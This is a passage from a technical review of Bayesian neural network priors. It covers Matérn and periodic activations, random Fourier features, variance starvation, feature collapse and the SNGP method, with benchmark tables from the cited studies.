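Gaussian weights also change the envelope. The input to a hidden unit then has variance ‖x‖² + β², and the unit responds only when this input falls in a narrow range. The prior variance therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/‖x‖. With β = 1, the variance at a distance of 10 from the origin is still 12% of its value at the origin, whereas the envelope formula gives practically zero. This may explain why, in the 2021 paper by Meronen and colleagues, locally stationary networks with 30 hidden units returned to the prior mean more slowly than the corresponding Gaussian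 processes.

Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024) argue in *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* that the two-valued weights severely hinder learning the posterior, and that the approximation with Gaussian weights performs worse than an activation learned together with the variances of the weights. Their own network matches the Gaussian process only on the range of inputs used to fit it. They warn that a network may be either over-confident or too uncertain outside that range.

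### Experiments on familiar data

Meronen and colleagues tested their Matérn activation on four UCI classification datasets, using tenfold cross-validation. Their networks had four hidden layers and used the Matérn activation in place of the Gaussian process that hybrid models put on top of a network. They averaged predictions over 100 dropout samples.

The table gives the negative log predictive density (NLPD), which penalises both errors and misplaced confidence, so lower is better. The sparse Gaussian process works on the raw inputs, and SV-DKL combines a neural network with a Gaussian process.

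| Dataset | Sparse GP | SV-DKL | Matérn-3/2 activation | Matérn-1/2 activation | Sine activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.344 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.522 | 0.314 |
| Connect-4 | 0.629 | 0.459 | 0.450 | 0.944 | 0.449 |
| Covtype | 0.494 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 1.20 | 0.119 |
| Diabetes | 0.506 | 0.691 | 0.486 | 1.05 | 0.487 |

The Matérn-3/2 activation did about as well as the hybrid on three datasets and much better on the smallest, Diabetes, where the hybrid was barely more accurate than guessing. It also did better than an RBF activation on three of the four. Meronen and colleagues attribute this kind of difference to the RBF prior being too smooth. But the sine activation, which they say induces an infinitely smooth prior, matched Matérn-3/2 almost exactly, so smoothness is unlikely to be the whole reason.

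They write that ReLU had consistently poor NLPD on these tasks, but give no figures. In their 2021 paper, which used a Laplace approximation and a slightly different network, ReLU and Matérn-3/2 differed by at most 0.04, and Matérn-3/2 was better only on Connect-4. All these test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so we can learn little from them about unfamiliar inputs.

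### Unfamiliar images and radar signals

In the experiment on unfamiliar images, Meronen and colleagues changed the activation of a single layer. They took a pre-trained GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, and inserted a layer of 512 units before its output layer. They trained only these two layers, on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images of planes, cars, birds, cats and deer. The test set also contained the other five classes: ships, trucks, frogs, dogs and horses.

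The score for the unfamiliar classes is the average of −log((5/4)(1 − confidence)) over the images. An image contributes zero when every class gets a probability of 20%, and infinity when one class gets 100%. The last column shows the confidence that would give the same average if every image had that confidence.

| Activation | Accuracy, familiar | NLPD, familiar | Score, unfamiliar | Equivalent confidence |
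|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 97.3% | 0.099 | 0.801 | 64% |
| Matérn-5/2 | 97.4% | 0.110 | 0.754 | 62% |
| Matérn-3/2 | 97.3% | 0.103 | 0.896 | 67% |
| Sine | 97.2% | 0.106 | 1.62 | 84% |
| Error function | 97.5% | 0.147 | 2.73 | 95% |
| ReLU | 97.3% | 0.181 | infinite | 100% |

This is better evidence about activations than comparisons of whole networks, because everything else stayed the same. Changing one layer considerably reduced confidence on unfamiliar images without lowering accuracy, but confidence was still about three times the ideal of 20%. ReLU's infinite score exaggerates the contrast, since a single image whose confidence rounds to 100% is enough to produce it.

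The pre-trained features may have made the task easier than it looks. The weights came from a public collection of CIFAR-10 networks, which had probably been trained on all ten classes. If so, the features already separated the "unknown" classes from the known ones, and the new layer only had to preserve that separation.

Meronen and colleagues also compared the spread of the outputs across ten dropout samples. In histograms, the spreads for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped almost completely with ReLU, but separated fairly well with the Matérn activations and decently with the error function. Meronen and colleagues report no AUROC for this comparison, so it is hard to say how much better one activation was than another.

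The third test was to recognise radar emitters, which can identify an aircraft. Using a simulator from the defence company Saab, Meronen and colleagues generated 55,000 training signals from 100 emitters. Each signal had a carrier frequency, a pulse width and a series of 25 to 250 pulse arrival times, some with missing or spurious pulses. The test set had 10,000 signals from the same emitters, 10,000 from unknown emitters that resembled them and 10,000 from very different ones.

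They again changed only one layer, from ReLU to Matérn-5/2. Accuracy was 59.3% with one and 59.5% with the other. Histograms of predictive entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the classes) showed that the Matérn network separated both groups of unknown emitters better. These histograms are the only evidence here.

The 2021 paper replaced dropout with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training, and trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The variance across sampled networks detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.961 for ReLU, 0.983 for local Matérn-3/2 and 0.987 for local RBF. For CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC was 0.974, 0.973 and 0.976 respectively. Local stationarity improved detection of house numbers somewhat and made almost no difference for CIFAR-100.

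### Certain of zero

None of these experiments tested inputs scaled far beyond the data. According to the 2021 paper, the variance of locally stationary models drops to zero there.

For regression, this is severe over-confidence. With the envelope from the one-observation example, the model's 95% interval for the function at x = 10 is 0 ± 0.008, which is more precise than the data justify.

Where the envelope is small, the posterior mean can stay near zero even at an observed point. Suppose the only observation is y = 1 at x = 8, with noise variance 0.01. The prior variance there is 0.0008, so the model treats most of the observed value as noise, and the posterior mean at x = 8 is only 0.08. Centring and scaling the inputs avoids this for the training data, but not for later inputs outside the training range.

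A random output bias helps a little. D'Angelo and Henning include one in their version of the RBF-network kernel, which adds a constant to the covariance everywhere. Far from the origin, each function then levels off at its own random value instead of zero. However, observations near the origin also reduce the uncertainty about this value. With a bias variance of 1, the variance far from the origin falls from 1 to 0.48 after the single observation y = 1 at x = 1.

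In classification, the same collapse can look like ideal behaviour. Far from the origin, every function in the posterior has a logit near zero, so a two-class model's averaged confidence is about 50%, and a confidence threshold would correctly reject the input.

However, each function assigns 50% on its own, as with the blurred photograph in the earlier example, whereas under a stationary RBF prior the individual functions disagree. D'Angelo and Henning measure uncertainty by this disagreement so that ambiguous inputs don't count as unfamiliar. With a locally stationary prior, their measure therefore gives almost no epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, where the model has the least information.

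Low confidence far from the training data doesn't require averaging over weights. In a trained network with one hidden layer of Matérn units, each unit's input grows in magnitude along almost every ray, so its output goes to zero. The logits then approach the output biases, as in an RBF network with output biases. The class probabilities become uniform only if these biases are equal.

### Inference and training

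Dropout has a related limitation, since switching off a hidden unit whose output is already zero changes nothing. With Matérn units, the variance across dropout samples therefore goes to zero far from the origin, regardless of the posterior. In their one-dimensional regression example, Meronen and colleagues found that the scale of the predicted variance depended strongly on the dropout rate and other settings. They used the example only to compare uncertainty near the data and away from it.

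The choice of inference method matters even near the data. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* repeats their two-dimensional classification test with both dropout and HMC. The Matérn activation came much closer to the target Gaussian process with HMC than with dropout. A learned activation, itself a small network with five hidden units, came closer still. The weak results with dropout are therefore partly due to the approximation rather than the prior.

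The shape of the activation makes training harder as well. A Matérn unit's output and gradient are both close to zero over most of its input range, so a unit can stop learning if its inputs move into that region. The activation also rises and then falls, so changing a weight in one direction can first increase a unit's output and then decrease it. Meronen and colleagues report that choosing a suitable learning rate was usually enough to deal with these problems. They used a different rate for each UCI dataset, from 0.00005 to 0.0005.

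The exception was ν = 1/2, whose activation jumps at zero. Its accuracy was only 37.6% on the five CIFAR-10 classes and 49% on Covtype. A sparse Gaussian process with the same exponential kernel reached 79% on Covtype, so the prior was not the main obstacle. Gradient descent can follow the activation's smooth decay, but the gradient does not include the benefit of moving an input across the jump.

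## Periodic activation functions and global stationarity

A locally stationary prior loses its variance far from the origin because each hidden unit responds only within a limited region. Units with periodic activations respond everywhere, and Meronen and colleagues proved in 2021 that they can give a prior that is stationary over the whole input space. The distribution of the incoming weights determines which stationary prior results.

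### Averaging over the phase

Take the activation σ(z) = √2 sin z and draw the bias b of each unit uniformly between −π and π. The bias acts as a phase, which slides the unit's wave sideways. With one input, the kernel is the average of

2 sin(wx + b) sin(wx′ + b) = cos(w(x − x′)) − cos(w(x + x′) + 2b)

The last term averages to zero because it runs through two full periods as b goes from −π to π. This leaves an average over the weight w alone:

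k(x, x′) = E[cos(w(x − x′))]

The kernel depends only on the difference between the inputs, whatever the distribution of w. If w has a density p(w) that is symmetric about zero, the average equals ∫p(w)exp(iwr)dw, with r = x − x′. Comparing this with Bochner's formula shows that the weight density is proportional to the spectral density, with p(w) = S(w)/2π. Drawing the weights from the spectrum of a chosen stationary kernel therefore produces that kernel.

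Gaussian weights of variance 1/ℓ² give the RBF kernel with length-scale ℓ. The Matérn family requires weights from a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian. With u degrees of freedom, its density is proportional to (1 + w²/u)^(−(u+1)/2). Setting u = 2ν makes this proportional to (2ν + w²)^(−(ν+1/2)), the Matérn spectral density for ℓ = 1. One degree of freedom (a Cauchy distribution) gives the exponential kernel, and three give Matérn-3/2. A Cauchy weight exceeds 10 in absolute value 6% of the time, a Student-t weight with three degrees of freedom 0.2% of the time, and a standard Gaussian weight practically never. Large weights produce waves that oscillate quickly, so heavier tails make the random functions rougher.

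The same argument works for several inputs, with w·x in place of wx. Independent Gaussian weights again give the usual RBF kernel. Independent Student-t weights give a product of one-dimensional Matérn kernels, one for each input. This product is stationary, but it differs from the usual Matérn kernel, which depends only on the straight-line distance between two points.

### Other waveforms

Any periodic activation, not only a sine wave, gives a stationary prior if each unit's phase is uniform over a full period. Shifting every input by c adds wc to each unit's phase, and a uniform phase has the same distribution after the shift.

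Meronen and colleagues work out two piecewise-linear examples, a triangle wave and a "periodic ReLU", which alternates between ramps and flat stretches. Both are sums of sine waves at odd multiples of a base frequency. With suitable scaling, both give the kernel

k(r) + k(3r)/81 + k(5r)/625 + …

where k is the kernel that the sine activation would give with the same weights. The terms after the first add up to at most 0.015, so the result is very close to the intended kernel. The main text of the paper calls the correspondence exact for the sine and approximate for the piecewise-linear waves. The proofs in the appendix by Meronen and colleagues show that all of these priors are exactly stationary, and that only the match to a particular Matérn or RBF kernel is approximate.

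The sine–cosine activation, sin z + cos z, needs no biases to give a stationary prior. The product of its values at two inputs is cos(w(x − x′)) + sin(w(x + x′)), and the second term averages to zero if w and −w are equally likely.

### Why the functions don't repeat

Each unit in such a network is periodic, yet under an RBF or Matérn prior the correlation between function values goes to zero as the inputs move apart, because the units have different periods.

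Suppose there are two frequencies, 1 and 1.1. At a separation of 31.4, the first wave has completed five periods and the second five and a half, so they cancel. At 62.8, they have completed ten and eleven periods, and the correlation returns to 1. If the frequencies are evenly spaced 0.01 apart, the waves do not realign until a separation of 628. A continuous spread of frequencies has no spacing, so the waves never realign. For standard Gaussian weights, the correlation is 0.61 at a separation of 1 and 0.000004 at a separation of 5.

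Pearce, Tsuchida and colleagues (2019), in *Expressive Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks*, had already found that cosine activations do not produce a periodic kernel, which they call slightly counter-intuitive. They used Gaussian biases, which lead to the nearly stationary cosine kernel given earlier. (Their printed formula has exp(2β²) in place of exp(−2β²). With β = 1, that would make the average of a squared cosine 4.2 at the origin, although it cannot exceed 1.)

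Pearce and colleagues make a network's functions periodic by changing the input instead of the activation. They replace x with the point (cos(2πx/p), sin(2πx/p)), which goes around a circle once each time x increases by p, and feed that point into an RBF network. All points on the circle are equally far from the origin, so the envelope is constant and the kernel is exactly the exp-sine-squared kernel.

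They also show how to combine such priors. Adding the outputs of two independent networks adds their kernels, and multiplying their hidden units in pairs multiplies the kernels. Multiplying the outputs does not work, because a product of two Gaussian processes is generally not Gaussian. They tested this on atmospheric carbon dioxide and airline passenger numbers, using 50 hidden units and HMC. A ReLU network alone either missed the seasonal pattern or extrapolated badly, and a periodic network alone could not follow the trend. The combined networks captured both, and their error bars widened over a ten-year forecast. The combined priors are non-stationary, so this is another case where uncertainty grows away from the data without stationarity, though the evidence is only a set of plots.

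### The cost of finite width

The construction by Meronen and colleagues closely resembles random Fourier features, a method for speeding up kernel methods that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. Rahimi and Recht started from a stationary kernel, sampled frequencies from its spectrum and replaced the kernel with the average of the resulting waves. *On The Relative Error of Random Fourier Features for Preserving Kernel Distance* (2022) restates their result that the average of cos(w·(x − x′)) over K sampled frequencies equals the kernel in expectation. Meronen and colleagues acknowledge the connection and add the interpretation as a prior over a network's weights, the Student-t result and the piecewise-linear waves.

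Research on Fourier features also shows that finite width does not change the prior covariance averaged over all possible weights. But once the frequencies are fixed, only the output weights remain random, and the correlation between distant inputs is an average of K cosines that no longer cancel completely.

Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, calculate the resulting error for two designs. The first gives each frequency a sine unit and a cosine unit with separate output weights. The correlation is then

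(1/K)Σⱼ cos(wⱼ·(x − x′))

When two inputs are far apart, each cosine has variance ½, so the correlation fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(2K). This is 0.13 for K = 30 and 0.02 for K = 1,000. The second design has one unit with a random phase per frequency, as in the sine network above. Its phase term also fails to cancel, which raises the standard deviation to 1/√K, or 0.18 for K = 30. The prior variance at a single input varies around 1, typically by 0.13 for K = 30, so the prior is not exactly stationary once the weights and phases are fixed.

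With the same number of output weights, the two designs have the same error when the inputs are far apart, because the first uses two weights for each frequency. When the inputs are close together, the first is more accurate for the RBF kernel. Meronen and colleagues cite this result as a possible advantage of the sine–cosine activation. However, their activation uses one weight for both the sine and the cosine, which leaves the term sin(w(x + x′)) in the kernel estimate. Far from the origin, the activation's error is as large as that of the random-phase design.

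With a single observation, errors of this size hardly matter. In the earlier example with y = 1 at x = 1, a leftover correlation of 0.13 at a distant input gives a posterior mean of 0.13 instead of 0, and a variance of 0.98 instead of 1.

Sutherland and Schneider also bound the largest error over a whole region. For an RBF kernel with one input and a region 20 length-scales wide, their bound guarantees that about 11,500 features of the first kind keep every correlation within 0.1 of its true value with 95% probability. The bound is conservative, so fewer features may be enough. For a region a thousand times wider, the required number rises only to about 17,400. A finite network can therefore approximate a stationary prior over a very wide region, but not over an unbounded one, however many features it has.

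### Variance starvation

Many observations cause a more serious problem. With fixed frequencies, the network is a Bayesian linear regression on D features. Let φ(x) be the vector of features, scaled so that its length is about 1, and let Φ contain one such vector for each training input. The posterior variance is

φ(x)ᵀ(I + ΦᵀΦ/s²)⁻¹φ(x)

Every feature is active at every input, so any observation helps determine the output weights that distant predictions depend on. In the ideal case where the feature vectors of n training inputs spread evenly over all D directions, the posterior variance is about 1/(1 + n/(Ds²)) everywhere. With 30 features, 300 observations and s² = 0.01, it is about 0.001, however far the input is from the data.

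This is the variance starvation that also affects models with a finite set of ReLU features. *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces* (Wang, Gehring and colleagues, 2017) named it and demonstrated it with 1,000 Fourier features for an RBF kernel. The observations came from one side of a one-dimensional range. The error bars were reasonable with 100 observations, worse with 1,000, and tiny compared with the errors in the mean prediction with 5,000. An exact Gaussian process fitted to the same 5,000 points remained uncertain away from them.

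Predictions can deteriorate away from the data even when there are more features than observations. In *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020), predictions with 2,000 features had visibly deteriorated there at 1,000 observations. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) notes that computation grows with the cube of the number of features, so adding features to match the data is computationally demanding.

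Rough kernels need even more features, because their frequencies come from a heavy-tailed distribution and a small sample represents the tails badly. *Variational Fourier features for Gaussian processes* (2016) includes a simple regression with such a kernel in which 100 random features did not reproduce the exact Gaussian process, while 100 deliberately constructed features reproduced it almost perfectly.

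A stationary prior can become over-confident far from the data when it is approximated with a finite set of features. The approximate kernel may be almost right for every pair of inputs, but small leftover correlations between distant inputs add up over thousands of observations.

### Uncertain frequencies

A full BNN can avoid starvation, because it also has uncertainty about the frequencies. Suppose the posterior for a weight w is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation δ. The average of sin(wx + b) is then

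exp(−δ²x²/2) sin(μx + b)

With δ = 0.1, the first factor is 0.61 at x = 10 and 0.01 at x = 30. A small uncertainty about the frequency becomes a large uncertainty about the phase far from the data. The individual functions keep oscillating with the same amplitude, but their peaks are in different places. The posterior mean therefore falls to zero (or to the output bias), while the variance remains. This variance depends on the size of the fitted output weights, so it need not equal the prior variance.

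A point-estimate network does not average in this way. If it has one hidden layer of sine units, its logits are bounded, so its confidence cannot approach 1 along a ray as it does in a ReLU network. But any finite sum of sine waves eventually comes arbitrarily close to repeating itself, so at some very distant inputs the network will make almost the same confident predictions as it does near the data.

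*Variational Orthogonal Random Features for Online Gaussian Processes* (2026) points out that once a model learns its frequencies and phases, its features are no longer a random sample whose average estimates the kernel. The same is true of a trained sine network. Its weight prior penalises unlikely frequencies during training, but the learned frequencies may still not follow the intended kernel's spectrum.

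### Small networks with accurate inference

Meronen and colleagues first tested their activations on the banana dataset, a two-class problem in the plane with curved, overlapping classes. They used one hidden layer of 30 units and sampled all the weights with HMC, running four chains of 10,000 iterations. Away from the data, the predictions returned to the prior, much like those of the corresponding Gaussian processes. All four periodic activations gave similar results. In a one-dimensional regression, a network with only ten hidden units also behaved like its infinite-width counterpart.

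These experiments match the theory well. Because HMC also samples the frequencies, the networks are less prone to starvation than models with fixed features. However, the results are plots of small problems, and HMC is too slow for most larger networks.

For larger problems, Meronen and colleagues put the periodic activation only in the last hidden layer and kept ReLU in the layers before it. They report that training difficulties were usually minor and that adjusting the learning rate was enough to fix them. Approximate inference was harder because the Laplace approximation and SWAG often estimated the uncertainty of the biases poorly. To compensate, Meronen and colleagues had to use roughly 100 hidden units for each dimension of the preceding features.

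Their treatment of the phase may contribute to the problem. The phases −π and π are identical, but the optimiser works with an unbounded number that a sigmoid converts into a phase between them. The two identical phases therefore correspond to −∞ and +∞, and a Gaussian centred on one trained value cannot wrap round from one to the other. This matters more than an ordinary error in a bias because the derivation depends on averaging over the whole circle of phases.

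### Tests on familiar data

The regression tests used a Laplace approximation on four UCI datasets with 506 to 16,599 examples. The table gives the NLPD, where lower is better, with the standard deviation over ten cross-validation folds.

| Last hidden layer | Boston | Concrete | Airfoil | Elevators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 ± 0.32 | 0.78 ± 0.16 | 0.51 ± 0.53 | 0.38 ± 0.03 |
| Local Matérn-3/2 | 0.71 ± 0.38 | 0.84 ± 0.28 | 0.11 ± 0.18 | 0.43 ± 0.04 |
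| Sine, Matérn-3/2 | 0.43 ± 0.27 | 0.73 ± 0.16 | 0.07 ± 0.15 | 0.37 ± 0.03 |
| Periodic ReLU, Matérn-3/2 | 0.38 ± 0.22 | 0.72 ± 0.18 | 0.08 ± 0.12 | 0.39 ± 0.03 |

Meronen and colleagues conclude that the globally stationary models estimate the target distribution better in all cases. But the differences from ReLU are smaller than the standard deviations on all four datasets. They attribute the spread mostly to some folds being harder than others. If so, a fold-by-fold comparison of the models would be more informative, but they do not report one. They also compared twelve combinations of periodic activation and kernel with a single ReLU network, and a different combination scored best on each dataset. With that many attempts, at least one would probably beat ReLU somewhere by chance.

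Some periodic networks did badly. On Elevators, the periodic ReLU with an RBF prior had an NLPD of 0.74 ± 0.73, roughly twice that of ReLU, which suggests that training failed on some folds.

On the four UCI classification datasets, most scores were nearly identical. The exception was Connect-4, where the sine activation with a Matérn-3/2 prior had a worse NLPD than ReLU (0.66 ± 0.03 against 0.57 ± 0.01) at about the same accuracy. With SWAG instead of the Laplace approximation, the sine network scored 0.50 ± 0.01 and ReLU 0.54 ± 0.12. Changing the inference method reversed the order of the two activations, so it is hard to attribute either result to the prior.

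### Rotated digits and unfamiliar images

To test mild shifts, Meronen and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 2,000 units in its last hidden layer on upright MNIST digits, then rotated the test digits in steps of ten degrees. Accuracy was similar for every activation. With the stationary activations, confidence fell more and NLPD was lower than with ReLU.

However, the stationary networks were still very over-confident. Their mean confidence never fell below about 55%, although accuracy dropped below 20%. The locally stationary RBF activation did about as well as the periodic ones, so global stationarity was not needed for the improvement.

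When Meronen and colleagues used only the trained weights, instead of averaging over weights with the Laplace approximation, the results were almost identical, apart from slightly higher confidence at rotations of 90 and 270 degrees. They suggest that the Laplace approximation may have done little to detect the shift. The experiment is therefore evidence that replacing ReLU can make a trained network less confident on rotated digits, but not that a stationary prior over functions is the reason, because a prior implies reversion only for a model that averages over its posterior.

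The SWAG experiment on CIFAR-10 from the previous section also included periodic layers. The table, from the appendix by Meronen and colleagues, sets their AUROC values beside those already given:

| Last hidden layer | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.974 | 0.961 |
| Local RBF | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| Sine, RBF | 0.942 | 0.988 |
| Local Matérn-3/2 | 0.973 | 0.983 |
| Sine, Matérn-3/2 | 0.965 | 0.981 |

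Both periodic layers detected house numbers better than ReLU did, but they did worse on CIFAR-100. Making the prior globally instead of locally stationary improved only one of the four results, by 0.001.

Meronen and colleagues argue that the CIFAR-100 column is hard to interpret, because those images resemble CIFAR-10 images and a good model may have low uncertainty on some of them. They prefer to check whether each model is more uncertain about house numbers than about CIFAR-100 images, since a person would find the house numbers more unusual. Of the five models, only the ReLU one fails this check. This is a reasonable test of whether uncertainty tracks visual similarity, but a model can pass it by becoming worse at detecting CIFAR-100, which doesn't help someone who needs to detect images from unknown classes.

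The table has no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise. Meronen and colleagues also chose the SWAG learning rate using the CIFAR-10 test images, which then served as the familiar images in the comparison. They did this for every activation, so it probably affects the ranking less than it affects the absolute values.

### Fitting a network to a chosen Gaussian process

The derivation with periodic units works only for stationary kernels whose spectrum is known and easy to sample. Sendera and colleagues instead adjust the activation and the weight variances together until the network's random functions match those of a target process. At each step they choose a set of inputs, sample the network's values there, and compare the means and covariances with the target's. They measure the difference with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability must move to turn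 one distribution into the other and has a simple formula for Gaussians.

An ordinary learned activation matches the target only on the range used to fit it, here −3 to 3, so a periodic activation was also tried. It is a sum of five cosines and five sines with learned frequencies and amplitudes, and it continued to match the target when the range of inputs was moved far from the training range.

Sendera and colleagues overstate the result when they say that this ensures global stationarity by design. Their biases are Gaussian, and the learned frequencies need not share a common period. For two learned frequencies ω₁ and ω₂, the kernel then contains a covariance between the values at x and (ω₁/ω₂)x that doesn't decay as x grows. Averaging over the bias only multiplies this covariance by exp(−(ω₁ − ω₂)²β²/2), which is 0.82 for frequencies of 2π and 2.2π with β = 1. Comparing the network with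 its target over a narrow range of inputs would not reveal the problem, because x and (ω₁/ω₂)x move apart as x grows.

On the Boston data, the periodic version had a root-mean-square error of 2.91 ± 0.83, compared with 2.86 ± 0.84 for the ordinary learned activation and 2.84 ± 0.90 for an earlier method that needs a deep network. The extra structure made no noticeable difference to accuracy on inputs similar to the training data.

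Sendera and colleagues also made the fitted prior adjustable by adding a second network, which takes the length-scale as input and produces the corresponding activation and weight variances. One can then tune the length-scale to the data, as in a Gaussian process. On a small regression problem, this gave a length-scale of 1.65, close to the 1.84 of the exact Gaussian process. On household electricity data with about two million rows, their network had a test error of 0.0549, compared with 0.0566 for a scalable approximation to a Gaussian process. The results improved further when they reduced the prior's influence during inference, and they suggest the prior may have suited these data poorly.

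The weight prior of Alberts and Bilionis, mentioned earlier, leaves the activation alone. It relies on decomposing the target kernel into fixed patterns φₙ, each with a prior variance λₙ. If aₙ is the amount of pattern φₙ in the network's function, the weights that produce this function receive a density proportional to

exp(−½ Σₙ aₙ²/λₙ)

Functions with a large amount of a low-variance pattern are therefore improbable under the prior. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics samples the weights, using random subsets of the patterns and inputs at each step. In practice, Alberts and Bilionis keep only a finite number of patterns. The prior does not penalize the patterns they leave out, so the network's architecture has to limit those.

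The approach is hard to apply to the RBF kernel, the most common stationary prior. The kernel's known patterns involve normalising constants that become extremely large, and the computation became unstable after about 100 terms, too few for a good approximation. The Brownian bridge kernel, whose patterns are sine waves on a bounded interval, suits the method better. However, its prior variance at a point t between 0 and 1 is t(1 − t), which varies with t and falls to zero at both ends, so the prior is not stationary. Sine waves give a stationary prior only when their phases have a suitable distribution, and here the phases are fixed.

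Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, argue that priors designed to match a Gaussian process reduce Bayesian deep learning to approximate Gaussian-process inference and give up the main advantage of deep networks, which is learning their own features. They instead learn a prior over the weights from a collection of related datasets. Like any prior estimated from past data, it is based on little evidence in regions where none of those datasets had inputs.

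The objection applies most strongly to networks with a single wide hidden layer. The image classifiers of Meronen and colleagues keep their deep feature extractors and use the periodic layer only at the end. Their prior is therefore stationary in the learned features, but adding a constant to every pixel value of an image can still change it.

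## Stationary output layers on learned features

When only the last hidden layer is stationary, the prior covariance has the form

k(x, x′) = k₀(h(x) − h(x′))

where k₀ is a stationary kernel such as the RBF, and h(x) is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute. The prior variance is k₀(0) at every input, whatever h is, so the model still has a constant level of uncertainty to revert to. But it reverts only if its covariances with the training inputs vanish, and this now requires an unfamiliar input to have unfamiliar features. Training also fits h to the labels, so the kernel is no longer strictly a prior.

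### Feature collapse

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, use the term feature collapse for a network that maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones. In their example, x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians, and the label is the sign of x₁ apart from some noise. The best classifier ignores x₂, so nothing in the training objective stops the network from discarding it. The input (1, 1000) then has the same features as an ordinary training input, although its second coordinate is a thousand standard deviations from the mean.

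The table shows how the feature map affects the uncertainty of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. It gives the prediction at (1, 1000) for four feature maps when the only observation is y = 1 at (1, 0), the length scale ℓ is 1, and the noise variance is 0.01.

| Features h(x) | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| (x₁, 0.01x₂) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| (x₁, 0.001x₂) | 0.60 | 0.64 |
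| x₁ only | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If x₁ is the only feature, the model is as certain at (1, 1000) as at the observation. Its kernel, exp(−(x₁ − x₁′)²/2), is stationary even in the raw inputs, but its correlations do not decay along x₂. As with the cosine kernel, predictions therefore do not always revert to the prior far from the data.

Some training objectives encourage feature collapse. Deep kernel learning trains the feature map together with a Gaussian process on top of it, by maximising the log marginal likelihood or a lower bound on it. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to the term −½ log det(K + s²I), which increases when training inputs have similar features. For two training inputs with prior correlation ρ, the determinant is (1 + s²)² − ρ². With s² = 0.01, moving their features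 together until ρ rises from 0 to 1 adds 1.96 to the log marginal likelihood, not counting any improvement in fit.

This explains why training inputs move closer together in feature space. An unfamiliar input ends up near them only if the network also discards whatever distinguishes it, which the objective allows but doesn't require. This happened in a two-dimensional example with two clusters of data, where the unconstrained network squeezed the plane almost onto a line and mapped a point from an empty region to a position among the training features.

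### Keeping distances roughly intact

The proposed remedy is to bound how much the feature map can shrink or stretch distances:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

A map with 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂ is called bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound prevents a trivial change in the input from moving its features far. The size of L₁ also matters. In the table, shrinking x₂ by a factor of 1,000 satisfies the condition with L₁ = 0.001, but the model has only partly reverted at a distance of 1,000.

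Residual connections make a lower bound possible. A residual block outputs x + g(x), its input plus a correction. If g never stretches distances by more than a factor α < 1, then by the triangle inequality the block multiplies any distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. A stack of n blocks therefore has L₁ = (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + α)ⁿ. These bounds are wide, since twelve blocks with α = 0.5 may multiply a distance by anything from about 0.0002 to 130.

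Spectral normalisation controls α. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. After each training step, the algorithm estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit c, rescales the matrix to bring the norm down to c. This alone does not prevent collapse, because a constant function also satisfies the limit. The lower bound comes from the residual connections, although the tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) credits spectral normalisation with preventing collapse.

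In practice, the settings usually don't meet the condition for the guarantee. If α is 1 or more, g can cancel x completely, and the lower bound disappears. Yet van Amersfoort and colleagues used c = 3 in 2021, and *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, uses c = 6. Batch normalisation can stretch distances further. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found factors of up to about 12 in the networks they examined, and they extended the normalisation to those layers. They also acknowledge that downsampling breaks the lower bound. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and their network has 640 features, so no continuous feature map can give every image different features.

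Whether real networks preserve distances therefore has to be tested. Wizgall and colleagues measured the rank correlation between input distances and feature distances among the closest quarter of input pairs. Spectral normalisation raised this correlation by 0.15 to 0.35 in all eight methods they tested, while weight decay, another form of regularisation, left it unchanged.

### SNGP step by step

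The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) combines these constraints with a stationary output layer. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) motivates it with a game in which an adversary chooses the true label of any input outside the training domain. With two classes, a prediction of 90% to 10% has a squared error of 1.62 if the adversary picks the less likely class, while a uniform prediction always has a squared error of 0.5. The uniform prediction therefore has the smallest worst-case error on these inputs. To make it there and not on inputs like the training data, the model needs a measure of how far an input is from that data.

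The definition of this distance, as the average squared distance to the training inputs, doesn't quite match the method. If half the data lie at −5 and half at 5, this average is 25 at 0 and 50 at 5, so the middle of the empty gap counts as closer to the data than the training inputs do. The variance of an RBF Gaussian process is more sensible because it depends mainly on the nearest observations.

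SNGP works as follows:

1. Train a residual network by gradient descent, applying spectral normalisation to the hidden layers after each step.
2. Pass the features h(x) through a layer of D = 1,024 random Fourier features, φ(x) = √(2/D)·cos(b − Wh(x)), whose random frequencies W and phases b stay fixed.
3. Compute each logit as φ(x)ᵀβ, and train the output weights β together with the hidden layers.
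4. After training, fit a Laplace approximation to β with one pass through the data. For each class, the inverse covariance is Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of the class for training input i.
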